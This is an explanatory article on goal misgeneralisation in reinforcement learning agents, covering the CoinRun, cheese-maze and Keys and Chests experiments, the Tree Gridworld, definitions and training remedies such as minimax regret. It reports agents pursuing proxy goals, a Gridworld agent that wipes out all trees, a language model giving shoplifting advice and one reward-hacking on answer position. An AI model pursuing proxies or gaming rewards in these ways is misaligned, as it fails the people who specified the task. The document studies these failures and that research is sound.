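# Goal misgeneralisation in reinforcement learning agents and where their planning happens in the network

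## Goals, planning and the networks under study

Goal misgeneralisation is a failure in which a trained agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. The standard example comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error. The agent receives a number (the reward) that depends on what happens when it acts, and training makes better-rewarded behaviour more likely. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to steer a mouse through mazes to cheese that was always in the top-right corner. When they moved the cheese elsewhere, the mouse still found its way through unfamiliar corridors, but it went to the top-right corner instead of the cheese.

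The agent's behaviour comes from its policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each action given what the agent observes. Here the policy is a neural network (a policy network) that takes a 64×64-pixel colour image of the maze and outputs probabilities for five actions (up, down, left, right and staying put). Reaching the cheese ends the episode and gives a reward of +10, the only reward available. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. Langosco and colleagues set γ to 0.999, so cheese 100 steps away counts for about 9.05 rather than 10, and a short route is worth slightly more than a long one.

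The training distribution is the set of mazes the agent meets in training and how often each one occurs. The test distribution consists of mazes in which the cheese has been moved. The intended goal is to reach the cheese, which is what the designers wanted and what the reward measured. Reaching the corner is a proxy goal, because it also takes the agent to the cheese in the training mazes but not in the test mazes.

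How closely the cheese's location matches the top-right corner depends on the training set. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) describes fifteen maze networks from the Langosco group. The nth network learned on mazes with the cheese on a random free square within the top-right n × n squares. The paper's analysis centres on the n = 5 network. For that network, the corner was only an approximate stand-in for the cheese, since the mouse still had to find the right square within the region. In some test mazes the mouse goes to the cheese, and in others it goes towards the corner.

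### Failures that resemble it

Langosco and colleagues informally define goal misgeneralisation as what happens when an agent trained on one reward earns little of it in a new environment because it still acts capably but appears to optimise a different reward. This definition concerns how the agent's behaviour looks from outside. The formal version compares how well a goal-seeking and a goalless description of the agent account for its path.

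In a capability failure, by contrast, the agent no longer acts competently. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, produced both failures in a single agent. The agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order in a three-dimensional world by following an expert bot. When they flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near one edge of the map. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that bot round the obstacles and collected repeated penalties, scoring worse than if it had stood still.

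Shah and colleagues also tighten the definition by requiring that the agent still be capable of the intended goal in the new setting, meaning that a little further tuning would teach it to achieve the goal much faster than training from scratch. Without this condition, an agent that had lost the ability to recognise cheese but still navigated competently to the corner might count as a case of goal misgeneralisation. They call their notion of capability provisional, and it is not easy to apply to a network that nobody has tried to retune.

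Goal misgeneralisation differs from reward misspecification, in which the designer specifies the wrong reward. Langosco and colleagues rewarded the mouse for reaching the cheese, so walking to the empty corner earned nothing. If they had instead rewarded it for reaching the corner, because the cheese was always there in training, the same walk would have earned the full 10 points. An agent with a misspecified reward does something unwanted and still scores well on that reward, whereas an agent whose goal has misgeneralised scores badly on the reward it was given. Correcting the reward function therefore doesn't fix goal misgeneralisation, because the reward function was already correct. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the two can look alike in one case, when a designer chooses a proxy that works well in training and fails only later.

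The last related concept is mesa-optimisation, in which a network learns an optimisation process that nobody built into it. Public discussions from 2016 onwards treated goal misgeneralisation mainly as a result of this, with the inner process searching for ways to achieve something other than what the designer had specified. Langosco and colleagues separate the two ideas because a network can pursue the wrong goal without containing an inner optimiser, and an inner optimiser can pursue the right goal by undesirable means. They acknowledge that the difference may vanish if mesa-optimisation is defined broadly enough, and they do not claim to have demonstrated mesa-optimisation. Shah and colleagues also do not require the network to represent a goal internally. The mouse's walk to the corner therefore shows how the agent behaves, but not what inside the network produces that behaviour.

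### The games and the training

The mazes come from Procgen, a set of 16 video games built to measure how well agents generalise. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced the set. A program generates a practically endless supply of levels for each game. Levels in Maze range from 3×3 to 25×25 squares and have no loops, so exactly one path joins any two squares. In CoinRun the player runs and jumps past saws, enemies and chasms to a coin at the far right. Heist is a maze with coloured keys and a gem behind locks.

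Training on many varied levels helps prevent overfitting. Cobbe and colleagues found that agents trained on few levels overfit badly, and that closing the performance gap between familiar and new levels could take as many as 10,000 training levels. Agents trained on a fixed sequence of levels looked competent but had learned almost nothing that carried over when the order became random. Langosco and colleagues trained on 100,000 levels, so memorisation of particular mazes is unlikely to explain their mouse's behaviour. The cheese stayed in the same position across these levels, even though the layouts varied widely.

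Their training method was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced. It trains two things together. The actor is the policy, which chooses actions. The critic estimates V(s), the discounted reward still to come from situation s. After each step one can compare what the critic expected with what followed:

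δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where r is the reward just received and s′ the new situation. If the critic put the value of a junction at 6 and the value of the next square at 8, and no reward arrived in between, δ is about 2, and the step turned out better than expected. PPO adds up the values of δ over the following steps, with shrinking weights, to get an estimate A of the action's advantage. Training then raises the probability of actions with positive A and lowers the probability of those with negative A, while the critic learns to predict better.

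PPO also puts a brake on each update. Let ρ be the action's new probability divided by its old one. The actor's objective is the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A)

where "clip" holds ρ within the stated bounds and ε is 0.2 for the maze agents. An action with positive advantage that had probability 0.5 adds nothing more to the objective once its probability passes 0.6. The textbook treatment in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) describes this as a discouragement of large updates and no hard limit on them. A small bonus for unpredictability keeps the actor from settling on one habit too early. With the default Procgen settings of Cobbe and colleagues, 256 copies of the game run for 256 steps between updates, and 200 million steps of training amount to about 3,000 such rounds.

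This procedure doesn't specify the cheese as the goal. The network receives only images, and the reward affects the updates only through δ. If the cheese is in the corner of every training maze, an actor that heads for the corner and one that heads for the cheese collect identical rewards, so the updates don't favour either. Which behaviour the actor learns must depend on something else, such as which is easier for the network to learn. The same ambiguity applies to the critic, which may learn to value something other than what the actor pursues, as it did in the CoinRun experiments.

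### Inside the policy network

Most Procgen studies use a network named after IMPALA, a distributed training system. Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues (2018) paired the system with a network of 15 convolutional layers in *IMPALA*, and Cobbe and colleagues adopted that network as their default.

A convolutional layer works on a stack of grids called channels. The input picture has three, for red, green and blue. To compute one cell of an output channel, the layer takes the 3×3 patch around that position in every input channel, multiplies each value by a learned weight and adds up the results. It uses the same weights at every position, so a filter that responds to cheese-coloured pixels produces a high value in its output channel wherever the cheese is. Because channels keep the layout of the maze, a researcher can read one almost like a map. A residual connection adds the input of a group of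 layers to their output, so those layers only have to compute a correction, and information can also bypass them unchanged.

*Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* (Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues, 2026) describes the IMPALA network layer by layer. The network has three blocks. Each block starts with a convolution, then halves the height and width of the grid by max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in a small window around every second cell. Two residual units follow, each with two convolutions, so a block has five convolutions in total. The three blocks reduce a 64×64 picture to 32×32, then 16×16, then 8×8.

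| Stage | Grid | Channels at base width | Width of one cell in image pixels | Receptive field in image pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input picture | 64×64 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| After block 1 | 32×32 | 16 | 2 | 21 |
| After block 2 | 16×16 | 32 | 4 | 61 |
| After block 3 | 8×8 | 32 | 8 | 141 |

Mini and colleagues report that the maze network has 3.5 million parameters and 128 channels in its second block, four times as many channels as the base version. After the third block, the network flattens the 8×8 grids into one list of numbers, which a fully connected layer (every input linked to every output) condenses, typically to 256 values. The actor uses these values to compute its action probabilities, and the critic uses them to compute its single estimate. If the maze network follows the standard proportions throughout, the fully connected layer holds about 2.1 million weights, more than half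 the total. Unlike the convolutions before it, which apply the same filters across the grid, this layer has separate weights for each cell, so a feature at the top right can count for more than the same feature at the bottom left. This makes it easy for the network to learn a preference for a corner in this layer.

The receptive field, in the last column, is the part of the picture that can affect a given cell. One 3×3 convolution moves information one cell in each direction. A cell is one pixel wide early in the network and eight pixels wide by the end, so the same operation carries information eight times as far. The largest mazes fit 25 squares across the picture's 64 pixels, or about 2.6 pixels per square. A cell at the end of the second block can therefore be affected by roughly 12 maze squares to either side, which is less than the whole maze. By the end of the third block, the entire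 picture can affect every cell. These figures are upper limits, since the trained weights may pass on much less.

Depth limits how such a network could solve a maze. Langosco and colleagues left out the recurrent part of the original design, so the agent has no memory and chooses each action in a single pass through the layers. Marking the corridor one square at a time from the cheese would take about one step of computation per square, and a winding route can have many more squares than the network has convolutions. Each step covers more distance on the coarser grids, but their cells are wider than the walls and corridors the network has to distinguish. For long routes the network must use some shortcut, perhaps recognising larger pieces of maze at once. DRC, the recurrent network in the Sokoban studies, runs its layers several times before each move, so information has more steps in which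 to travel.

### Planning and rules of thumb

A mouse that threads a new maze to a distant corner seems to be planning its route, but whether it does depends on what the word means. The most useful definition for these networks comes from Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. They take a plan to be a sequence of possible future actions, and they set three conditions for planning:

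1. the agent forms plans;
2. it evaluates them by predicting their consequences;
3. the plans influence what it does.

Earlier definitions of planning required an explicit model of the environment. MuZero, a game-playing system, has one and runs a tree search over the model's predictions before acting. The maze and Sokoban agents are model-free. Their designers did not give them a model, explicitly make them learn one, or give them a search procedure. Bush and colleagues therefore require only that the agent predict the consequences of its actions, by whatever method it learned in training.

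An agent that appears to plan may instead be following a learned rule of thumb that yields the same moves. In Sokoban, the player must push boxes onto targets and cannot pull them, so a box pushed into the wrong corner is stuck there. One agent might avoid this mistake because it has learned not to push boxes towards corners without targets, while another might work out that the push would leave the box stuck and choose a different route. On most boards, an observer could not tell the two agents apart. Bush and colleagues raise this doubt about DRC agents, which play Sokoban very well and improve when given extra time to compute. Both facts suggest planning, but a sufficiently rich set of heuristics could also explain them.

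Finding information about future moves inside the network supports the first condition, although that information might not affect the network's choices. Testing the third requires an experiment that alters the supposed plan and changes the behaviour accordingly. The second condition is the most demanding and the least precise. Bush and colleagues look for signs that the agent abandons or improves a bad plan, which is reasonable for Sokoban, where a tempting route can turn out to be impossible. This test is harder to apply to mazes. In a maze without loops, an agent can find the route by filling in dead ends until only one corridor remains, without ever comparing two routes. The definition, which Bush and colleagues present as pragmatic, does not settle whether each dead end counts as a rejected plan or whether this procedure evaluates no plans at all.

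Whether an agent plans is a separate question from whether it has the right goal. An agent that plans can have exactly the goal its designers intended, and a mouse can end up in the wrong corner just by following rules of thumb. If a network does evaluate plans, the standard it uses to rank them is an obvious place to look for its goal.

Researchers can test an agent in altered levels to see which goal its behaviour fits, but these tests cannot distinguish planning from a heuristic that produces the same moves. Theoretical work addresses when training should be expected to produce a proxy goal. To study what the network represents internally, researchers train probes on its activations, the values it computes for a particular input, and check whether the position of the cheese or the agent's next moves can be read from them. The network may not use the information a probe finds, so researchers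 also intervene on the activations, for instance by patching in activations from another maze, to see whether the action changes. They can study the weights to learn how one layer's activations produce the next layer's, and a claim that a network carries out a particular planning procedure needs this kind of evidence.

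## Experiments in which trained agents pursue the wrong goal

Langosco and colleagues ran four experiments on games adapted from Procgen, including the maze with the moved cheese. In each, they trained an agent on levels where the intended goal and a proxy required much the same behaviour, then tested it without further training on altered levels where the two required different behaviour. These were the first demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation in deep reinforcement learning, and other groups have since rerun or rebuilt all four.

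| Game | Training levels | Change at test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin always at the right-hand end, next to a wall | Coin at a random reachable spot | Ran to the right-hand end, generally ignoring the coin |
| Maze with cheese | Cheese always in the top-right corner | Cheese at a random spot | Went to the top-right corner |
| Maze with line and gem | Yellow diagonal line at a random spot | A yellow gem and a red diagonal line instead | Chose the gem 89% of the time |
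| Keys and Chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

In CoinRun and the cheese maze, the rewarded object is always in the same part of the level, so an agent can do well by learning a direction or a place. The line-and-gem maze rules this out because no position predicted the reward in training. At test, the agent had to choose between an object of the right colour and one of the right shape. The 89% comes from 102 test runs and excludes those in which the mouse had to cross the red line to reach the gem. Whether choosing the gem is a mistake depends on what the designer wanted, since someone who rewards an agent for reaching yellow lines could want it to seek yellow things or to seek lines.

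In Keys and Chests, a modified version of Heist, the intended goal is to open chests, and the proxy is to collect keys. Only opening chests earns reward, and each chest uses up one collected key. Keys are scarce in training, so nearly every one is worth fetching. At test, half of them are useless, and fetching those delays the remaining rewards. Langosco and colleagues describe the agent as collecting as many keys as it can while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest that it learned this because collecting keys gives more frequent feedback than opening chests.

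Sometimes the agent spent the rest of an episode trying to reach pictures of the keys it already had, which were shown in the inventory display at the top right of the screen. An attraction to anything that looks like a key explains this better than a goal of owning more keys.

### Coins collected by accident

An agent that crosses a CoinRun level from left to right will often touch the coin without trying to and earn the full reward, so even an agent that ignores the coin has a raw success rate that makes it look partly successful. To correct for this, Langosco and colleagues calculated how often a policy would touch the coin if the coin were invisible. Their agent, trained with the coin always at the end of the level, touched it somewhat more often than this baseline. Seeing the coin may therefore have had a small effect on the agent's path, even though the agent usually ran past it.

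How often a trained agent gets the coin is hard to interpret without a baseline. In a later replication, *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) retrained the standard agent and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, while a crude policy that switched at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving down and right got it in 55.50%. With so many levels the gap is not due to chance, but it is weak evidence that the agent was looking for the coin, because a trained agent also avoids monsters and gets stuck less often, so it passes more coins. Armstrong and colleagues favour this explanation, and they show the agent jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it. They note that their scores differ considerably from those of Langosco and colleagues, one of whom confirmed to them that the 2022 paper used a different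 baseline.

Hiding the coin from the same trained agent avoids the problem, because the agent's other skills stay the same. Shah and colleagues did this in their replication, which used a different training algorithm (V-MPO) and a network with memory. Averaged over ten random seeds (the numbers that set the starting weights and other chance elements of training), the agent earned almost the same reward with the coin hidden as with it visible, so it was collecting nearly all its coins by accident. The failure is therefore not limited to PPO or to networks without memory.

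### How much variety in training is enough

Langosco and colleagues also trained CoinRun agents with the coin placed at random in varying proportions of the training levels. Random placement in just 2% of levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralisation, and higher proportions reduced it further. In those levels, an agent that ran past the coin missed the reward, so training favoured pursuing the coin over running to the end of the level.

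The maze agent was harder to correct. Langosco and colleagues enlarged the top-right region where the cheese could appear, from size 1 to size 16. As the region grew, the agent performed better on mazes with the cheese placed anywhere, but it kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. They found this somewhat surprising, since the cheese was no longer always in the corner. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, retrained the agent with regions up to size 10 and saw the same trend.

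A narrower spread was enough in CoinRun. Shah and colleagues found that an agent trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level went on to collect coins placed anywhere in the level. The geometry of the games may account for the difference. A rule such as "run right and take the coin when it is near" works wherever the coin is, because the agent crosses the whole level. The corresponding rule for the maze, "go to the top right and take the cheese when it is near", fails when the cheese is at the bottom left. If so, the extra variety in CoinRun may have taught the agent to take nearby coins without removing its preference for going right.

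The 2% figure is not a general threshold either. Langosco and colleagues tried no share of corrective levels between zero and 2%, so their results left open whether a handful would always be enough. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the cheese maze and Keys and Chests as simple gridworlds and varied the share of training levels that separate the intended goal from the proxy. With ordinary training, goal misgeneralisation persisted in both until the share reached about 10%. In a third game, where the cheese usually sat on a dish and the dish was the proxy, 1% was enough to prevent it.

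### The actor and the critic learn different proxies

Langosco and colleagues tested whether the critic had learned the right goal even though the actor had not. They compared its value estimates on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, some with a coin visible and some without. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. Position in the level would have predicted reward well in training. The coin was always at the end, so the main uncertainty was whether the agent would survive the obstacles on the way.

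Langosco and colleagues made attribution maps to find out what in the picture raised the critic's estimate. These maps show how much the estimate would change if each pixel changed slightly. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin. The maps are hard to interpret. Buzzsaws, which kill the player, sometimes appeared to raise the estimate, so the researchers looked only at the size of each effect, not its sign. They also acknowledge that the coin might matter somewhat. The comparison of images with and without a coin is stronger evidence because it varies the coin itself.

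They then replaced the solid wall at the end of the level with one the agent could walk through. An actor that shared the critic's preference should have stopped at the wall, or come back to it after passing through. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and every time it went through and kept going right. In a typical episode, the critic's estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall and was lower once the agent had passed it. The critic therefore values getting to the wall, while the actor simply moves right. This difference is hidden in ordinary levels, because a solid wall stops an agent that is trying to move right at the place the critic values most.

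The training method helps to explain how an actor can learn a different proxy from the critic that guided it. The critic affects the actor only during training, through the advantage estimates, and at test the actor chooses its actions without it. As the agent approached the end of a training level, each step right tended to raise the critic's estimate, so PPO made moving right more likely. No training level had any space beyond the wall, so no update discouraged moving right there. Langosco and colleagues conclude that goal misgeneralisation could occur even if the critic had learned the true value of every situation. However, the space beyond the wall was also new to the critic, so its lower estimate there could be inaccurate.

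Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found further signs that a CoinRun agent hardly responds to the coin. They let the agent hand control to an expert whenever its action probabilities showed that it was uncertain. The agent did so most often at the right-hand wall, where the coin had been during training, and rarely when it met the coin in the middle of a level.

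Trinh and colleagues then trained two controllers to decide when to call the expert. The first received the raw image, and called the expert on 11.4% of occasions when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The second received only the features that the agent's own network had computed from the image. It called the expert on 6.1% of occasions with the coin present and 13.4% with it absent, mostly near ledges. Trinh and colleagues take this to suggest that the agent's features do not represent the coin at all. The evidence does not establish this, since the features may represent the coin weakly and the controller may have failed to use that information.

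### Failures in other kinds of agent

Shah and colleagues show that an agent can pursue the wrong goal even when no object has been moved. In their Monster Gridworld, an agent earns a point for each apple and loses a point whenever a monster catches it. A shield destroys the next monster that touches the agent. They trained one agent on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present and shields were useful. When they ran it for 200 steps, it destroyed most of the monsters but kept collecting shields it no longer needed, and it gathered fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step episodes. Nobody had altered the game; the agent had created the unfamiliar situation itself by destroying the monsters. Training on 100-step episodes was enough to prevent the problem.

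Shah and colleagues' Tree Gridworld has no separate training and testing phases. The agent earns reward by chopping trees and learns continuously in an environment that never resets, where trees grow back faster when more of them are standing. At first the agent chopped so poorly that any improvement increased its reward. Once it was competent, it cut down nearly all the trees and then earned almost no reward for a long period before it learned to spare trees when few remained. When the researchers set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the agent wiped out the trees permanently. They interpret the initial collapse as pursuit of the proxy "chop as fast as possible". But an agent whose goal was a sustainable harvest would have done the same if it had not yet learned how slowly a sparse forest recovers.

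Goal misgeneralisation also occurred without reinforcement learning in Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. Its prompt contained ten worked examples of a dialogue in which the computer asks for the values of two unknown variables and then evaluates an expression. Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns, but when given an expression with none, such as 6 + 2, it asked for the value of 6 before answering. This behaviour fitted the goal of asking at least one question, which every example had satisfied.

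InstructGPT, another language model, is a less certain example. Its developers had tuned it on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, yet it gave detailed advice on shoplifting. If its training included few harmful requests, it may have learned to be informative whatever the question. But the developers had told raters to put helpfulness first, so the ratings may have favoured such advice, in which case the fault would lie in the reward. Shah and colleagues leave the question open. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a case closer to the maze, in which a language model trained on questions whose correct answer was option A learned to pursue the answer's position.

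Shah and colleagues designed many of their examples to produce goal misgeneralisation, but they came across the agent that followed a misleading bot, described earlier, in an existing system. The examples show that goal misgeneralisation can happen in very different learning systems but, as they point out, give little evidence of how often it happens when nobody is trying to cause it.

### Colour, shape and the random seed

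In many of the original line-and-gem tests, the agent may have chosen the gem because it could not see the red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) noticed this problem in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, for which they trained over 1,000 agents to find out why agents seemed to favour colour over shape. The game draws each maze at 512×512 pixels and shrinks it to 64×64 for the agent. In a sample of 100 levels, the shrinking erased the line in about half and the gem in only about 20%.

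They therefore built a simpler version with 5×5 mazes, clearly visible objects in pure colours, and no dead ends, so that the mouse never had to cross one object to reach the other. They estimated that the mouse still steps on an object by chance, on its way elsewhere, about 20% of the time, so they counted an 80% rate of choosing an object as a full preference for it. They measured competence by episode length, which averages about 4 steps for a trained agent and 96 for one that moves at random.

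Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, which set both the network's initial weights and the training mazes. Most of the agents then preferred a yellow gem to a red line, as in the 2022 result, though several had no preference. When the red line was replaced with a green one, many of the same agents chose the line, while others still chose the gem. Two agents with the same training procedure and similar skill could thus appear to have opposite goals.

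The proposed explanation is based on how the input picture is split into red, green and blue grids. Yellow is high in both the red and green grids, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through either, and nothing in training favours one over the other. An agent that relies on the green grid cannot detect a red line on a black background, so it goes to the yellow gem. Its apparent preference for yellow is therefore partly a failure to detect red.

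If this account is right, agents that choose a green line over a red one should also choose a yellow gem over a red line. Among 100 agents trained on black backgrounds, the first preference explained 56% of the variation in the second (R² = 0.56), which supports the account but leaves much of the variation unexplained. This account alone doesn't explain the choice between a green line and a yellow gem, because both objects are visible in the green grid. An agent that uses this grid and picks the line may be responding to shape.

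Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where only the red grid contains the object. They expected no goal misgeneralisation, but when offered a yellow line or a red gem, the agents split roughly evenly, which they say they cannot explain. The apparent preference for colour also does not hold in every maze. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) found that shape influenced their agents' choices more than colour did.

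Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line and tested each on 11 pairs of objects, with 1,000 mazes per pair. Some agents behaved unlike almost all the others. Only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. Another did worse than random movement when both objects were lines of a single primary colour. Preferences this strong are not noise, given the number of mazes, but their rarity is much less certain. One case in 512 is compatible with a true rate as high as about 1%, and the researchers found these agents by searching thousands of measurements for oddities. Still, a test of a few training runs would probably have missed them.

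### Several goals can fit the same behaviour

Shah and colleagues illustrate the problem of inferring a goal from behaviour with a program that learns to book flights from a customer's past choices. It gives each flight a score, adding up weights for its cost (c), its number of stops (s) and whether it flies at night (n). In their example, the customer's choices tell the program only that

3c ≥ s,  n ≥ c + s,  c + n ≥ s.

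The customer dislikes high prices, stops and night flights, with true weights of c = −1, s = −5 and n = −3 respectively. The weights c = 1, s = −5 and n = 2 also reproduce all her past choices, because her strong dislike of stops settled each one, but they describe someone who likes expensive night flights. When the program chooses between flights that differ mainly in price and time of day, the second set leads it to book the one she would like least.

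The agents' behaviour is ambiguous in the same way. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that other goals might explain it, but say they needed only to show that a plausible proxy exists. In CoinRun, "move right" and "go to the tall wall that faces left" predict the same run through an ordinary level. The test with the permeable wall distinguished between these two goals, and its result is evidence against the second as an account of the actor. The test does not distinguish "move right" from other goals such as "keep moving into new scenery". A new test can rule out some candidate goals, but only if the candidates predict different behaviour in that test.

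They report no comparable test for the cheese maze. The mouse's detours through winding corridors are evidence against a simple habit of moving up or right whenever possible, but they don't show whether it is aiming for the corner square itself, the region around it, or some visual feature usually found there. Evidence from the enlarged cheese regions complicates this further, because an agent can respond to both location and cheese. "The goal is the corner" may therefore summarise most paths fairly well while poorly describing what determines them.

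An agent can also appear to pursue the wrong goal because it has a wrong belief, as in the Tree Gridworld, or because it fails to see something, as with the vanishing red line. In principle, experiments on behaviour alone can identify an agent's goal, but *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) lists the strong assumptions this requires. The observer must see everything relevant and be free to design new environments, and the agent must pursue its goal optimally and generalise perfectly to every new environment. Experimenters can redesign Procgen levels at will, but the agents get stuck and miss objects a few pixels wide, and their preferences vary with the random seed, so they do not meet the conditions on optimality and generalisation.

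## Theory and training comparisons on when a proxy goal is learned

Even when an observer can't tell which goal an agent has, its behaviour may still fit some goal better than it fits no goal at all. Langosco and colleagues base their formal definition of goal misgeneralisation on this comparison. They take over a distinction by Orseau and colleagues between agents, which choose actions to achieve something, and devices, which only react to what they observe. Let τ be a trajectory, meaning the sequence of situations and actions in one episode. Its probability under each description is

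p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) η_dev(d)

The first sum runs over possible reward functions R. Each term multiplies the probability that an agent pursuing R would produce τ by η_agt(R), the plausibility of R before observing the agent. The second sum does the same for devices d, which are fixed rules mapping observations to actions. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralisation if it earns low reward in the test environment and p_agt is greater than p_dev on average over the trajectories it produces there.

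Purposeful movement favours the first description, as a small example shows. Suppose a mouse walks 20 steps along a winding corridor to one of 400 squares, and each step is in the only direction that brings it closer. Random moves in four directions would produce this path with probability (1/4)²⁰, or about one in a trillion. Now suppose the mouse is an agent heading for that square. At each step it moves at random with some unknown probability ε and otherwise takes the best step. If every ε from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the path has a probability of about 0.06. Dividing by 400, because any square could have been the goal, gives about 0.00016, which is still far higher than the probability under random moves.

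Langosco and colleagues tested the definition in a 20×20 gridworld, where each candidate reward function gives a reward of 1 for reaching one particular square. They scripted the trajectories instead of training agents to produce them. The table gives negative log-likelihoods (−log p), so a lower number means a more probable trajectory.

| Scripted behaviour | As an agent | As a device | Probability of agency |
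|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal in its training position | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the old position after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Wanders from an unfamiliar starting square | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

If both descriptions are equally plausible beforehand, the probability of agency is

P(agent | τ) = p_agt / (p_agt + p_dev) = 1 / (1 + e^(a − b))

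where a and b are the negative log-likelihoods as an agent and as a device. For the misgeneralising trajectory, a − b is −15.9, so the exponential is about 0.0000001 and the probability is almost 1. For the capability failure, a − b is 3 and the formula gives about 0.047. The printed value is 0.0674, a gap that rounding in the 72 and 69 can explain. The wandering policy moves at random for 50 steps unless it happens on the one path it has memorised. Fifty random moves have a negative log-likelihood of 50 × log 4, or about 69, so the device description fits them about as well as pure chance does. Describing them as the pursuit of a goal makes the fit slightly worse.

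The policy that goes to the wrong square and the one that always finds the goal have the same probability of agency. The first differs only in its low reward, so the definition needs both parts.

The test is impractical for the Procgen agents. The gridworld has at most 400 candidate goals, while a reward function for a video game could depend on anything in the picture. The test would require a sensible prior over all these functions and, for each one, the probability that an agent pursuing it would take the observed path. Estimating that probability directly could mean training a new agent for every function. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that a useful prior is hard to define and that the computation soon becomes intractable.

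The result also depends on which devices are allowed. The gridworld devices could observe only the type of square directly ahead, so none could navigate to a distant location. A device that could observe its own coordinates could store the right move for every square and walk to the old goal from anywhere. Whether it would count as an agent depends on how much weight the prior gives such a table of moves.

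### Conditions and conjectures

The definition classifies a failure that has already happened. To predict one, Langosco and colleagues propose two necessary conditions. First, the training levels must be varied enough for the agent to learn skills that work elsewhere, because an agent that has memorised action sequences will not act competently in a new level. Second, some proxy must correlate with the intended goal in training but diverge from it at test. An agent that earns high reward in training must be pursuing something correlated with that reward, so it can pursue the wrong goal at test only if that correlation breaks.

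These conditions are easy to meet, since nearly every realistic task needs varied training and has many proxies. They are not sufficient for the agent to learn a proxy, because the intended goal also fits the training data. Which goal the agent learns depends mostly on inductive bias, the tendency of a network and its training method to favour some solutions over others that fit equally well.

Langosco and colleagues expect this bias to favour proxies that are easier to learn. A proxy may depend on simpler features ("move right" works without recognising a coin) or be denser, meaning that the agent achieves it more often than the intended goal. They compare this with evolution, which selected humans for reproductive success but produced people who care more about food and love than about their number of descendants.

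How density helps is less obvious, because training gives no reward for the proxy. A plausible explanation in Keys and Chests is that the critic learns that holding a key predicts a reward. Its value estimate then rises when the agent picks up a key, and PPO reinforces the pickup immediately.

The 2022 experiments did not vary simplicity or density separately from everything else, so they could not test either conjecture. An experiment by Abdel Sadek and colleagues comes closer to testing the one about simplicity. In their game with cheese on a dish, the agent observes a stack of grids, in which one grid marks the cheese and one or more identical grids mark the dish. With a single dish grid, ordinary training was fairly robust even when few levels separated the two objects. Adding more copies made the agent much more likely to pursue the dish. The rewards and mazes stayed the same, so the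 change must come from how prominently the proxy appeared in the input. The main experiments used six copies to produce a clearer failure.

### Average return and worst-case regret

Inductive bias has room to operate when pursuing the proxy costs little in training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues analyse how much room two training objectives leave. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises expected value, the average return over the training levels. The alternative is to minimise worst-case regret. If V(π; θ) is the return that policy π can expect in level θ, its regret there is

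G(π; θ) = max_π′ V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

which is the shortfall from the best possible policy for that level. Minimax regret training looks for the policy whose expected regret is smallest when an adversary chooses the levels to make it as large as possible.

Suppose the cheese is in the corner in 99% of training mazes and elsewhere in the other 1%. Finding it earns a reward of 1, and for simplicity the length of the route doesn't matter. We can compare a perfect cheese-seeker, a corner-seeker that never finds the cheese by accident when it is elsewhere, and a clumsy cheese-seeker that has a 1% chance of failing in any maze.

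| Policy | Average training return | Regret with cheese in the corner | Regret with cheese elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect cheese-seeker | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Corner-seeker | 0.99 | 0 | 1 |
| Clumsy cheese-seeker | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The corner-seeker and the clumsy cheese-seeker have the same average return on the training mazes, so training that stops within 0.01 of the optimum could produce either. An adversary can choose mazes that all have the cheese outside the corner, which gives the corner-seeker a regret of 1 and the clumsy cheese-seeker a regret of 0.01. If 95% of the mazes in deployment have the cheese outside the corner, the corner-seeker earns 0.05 on average and the clumsy cheese-seeker earns 0.99.

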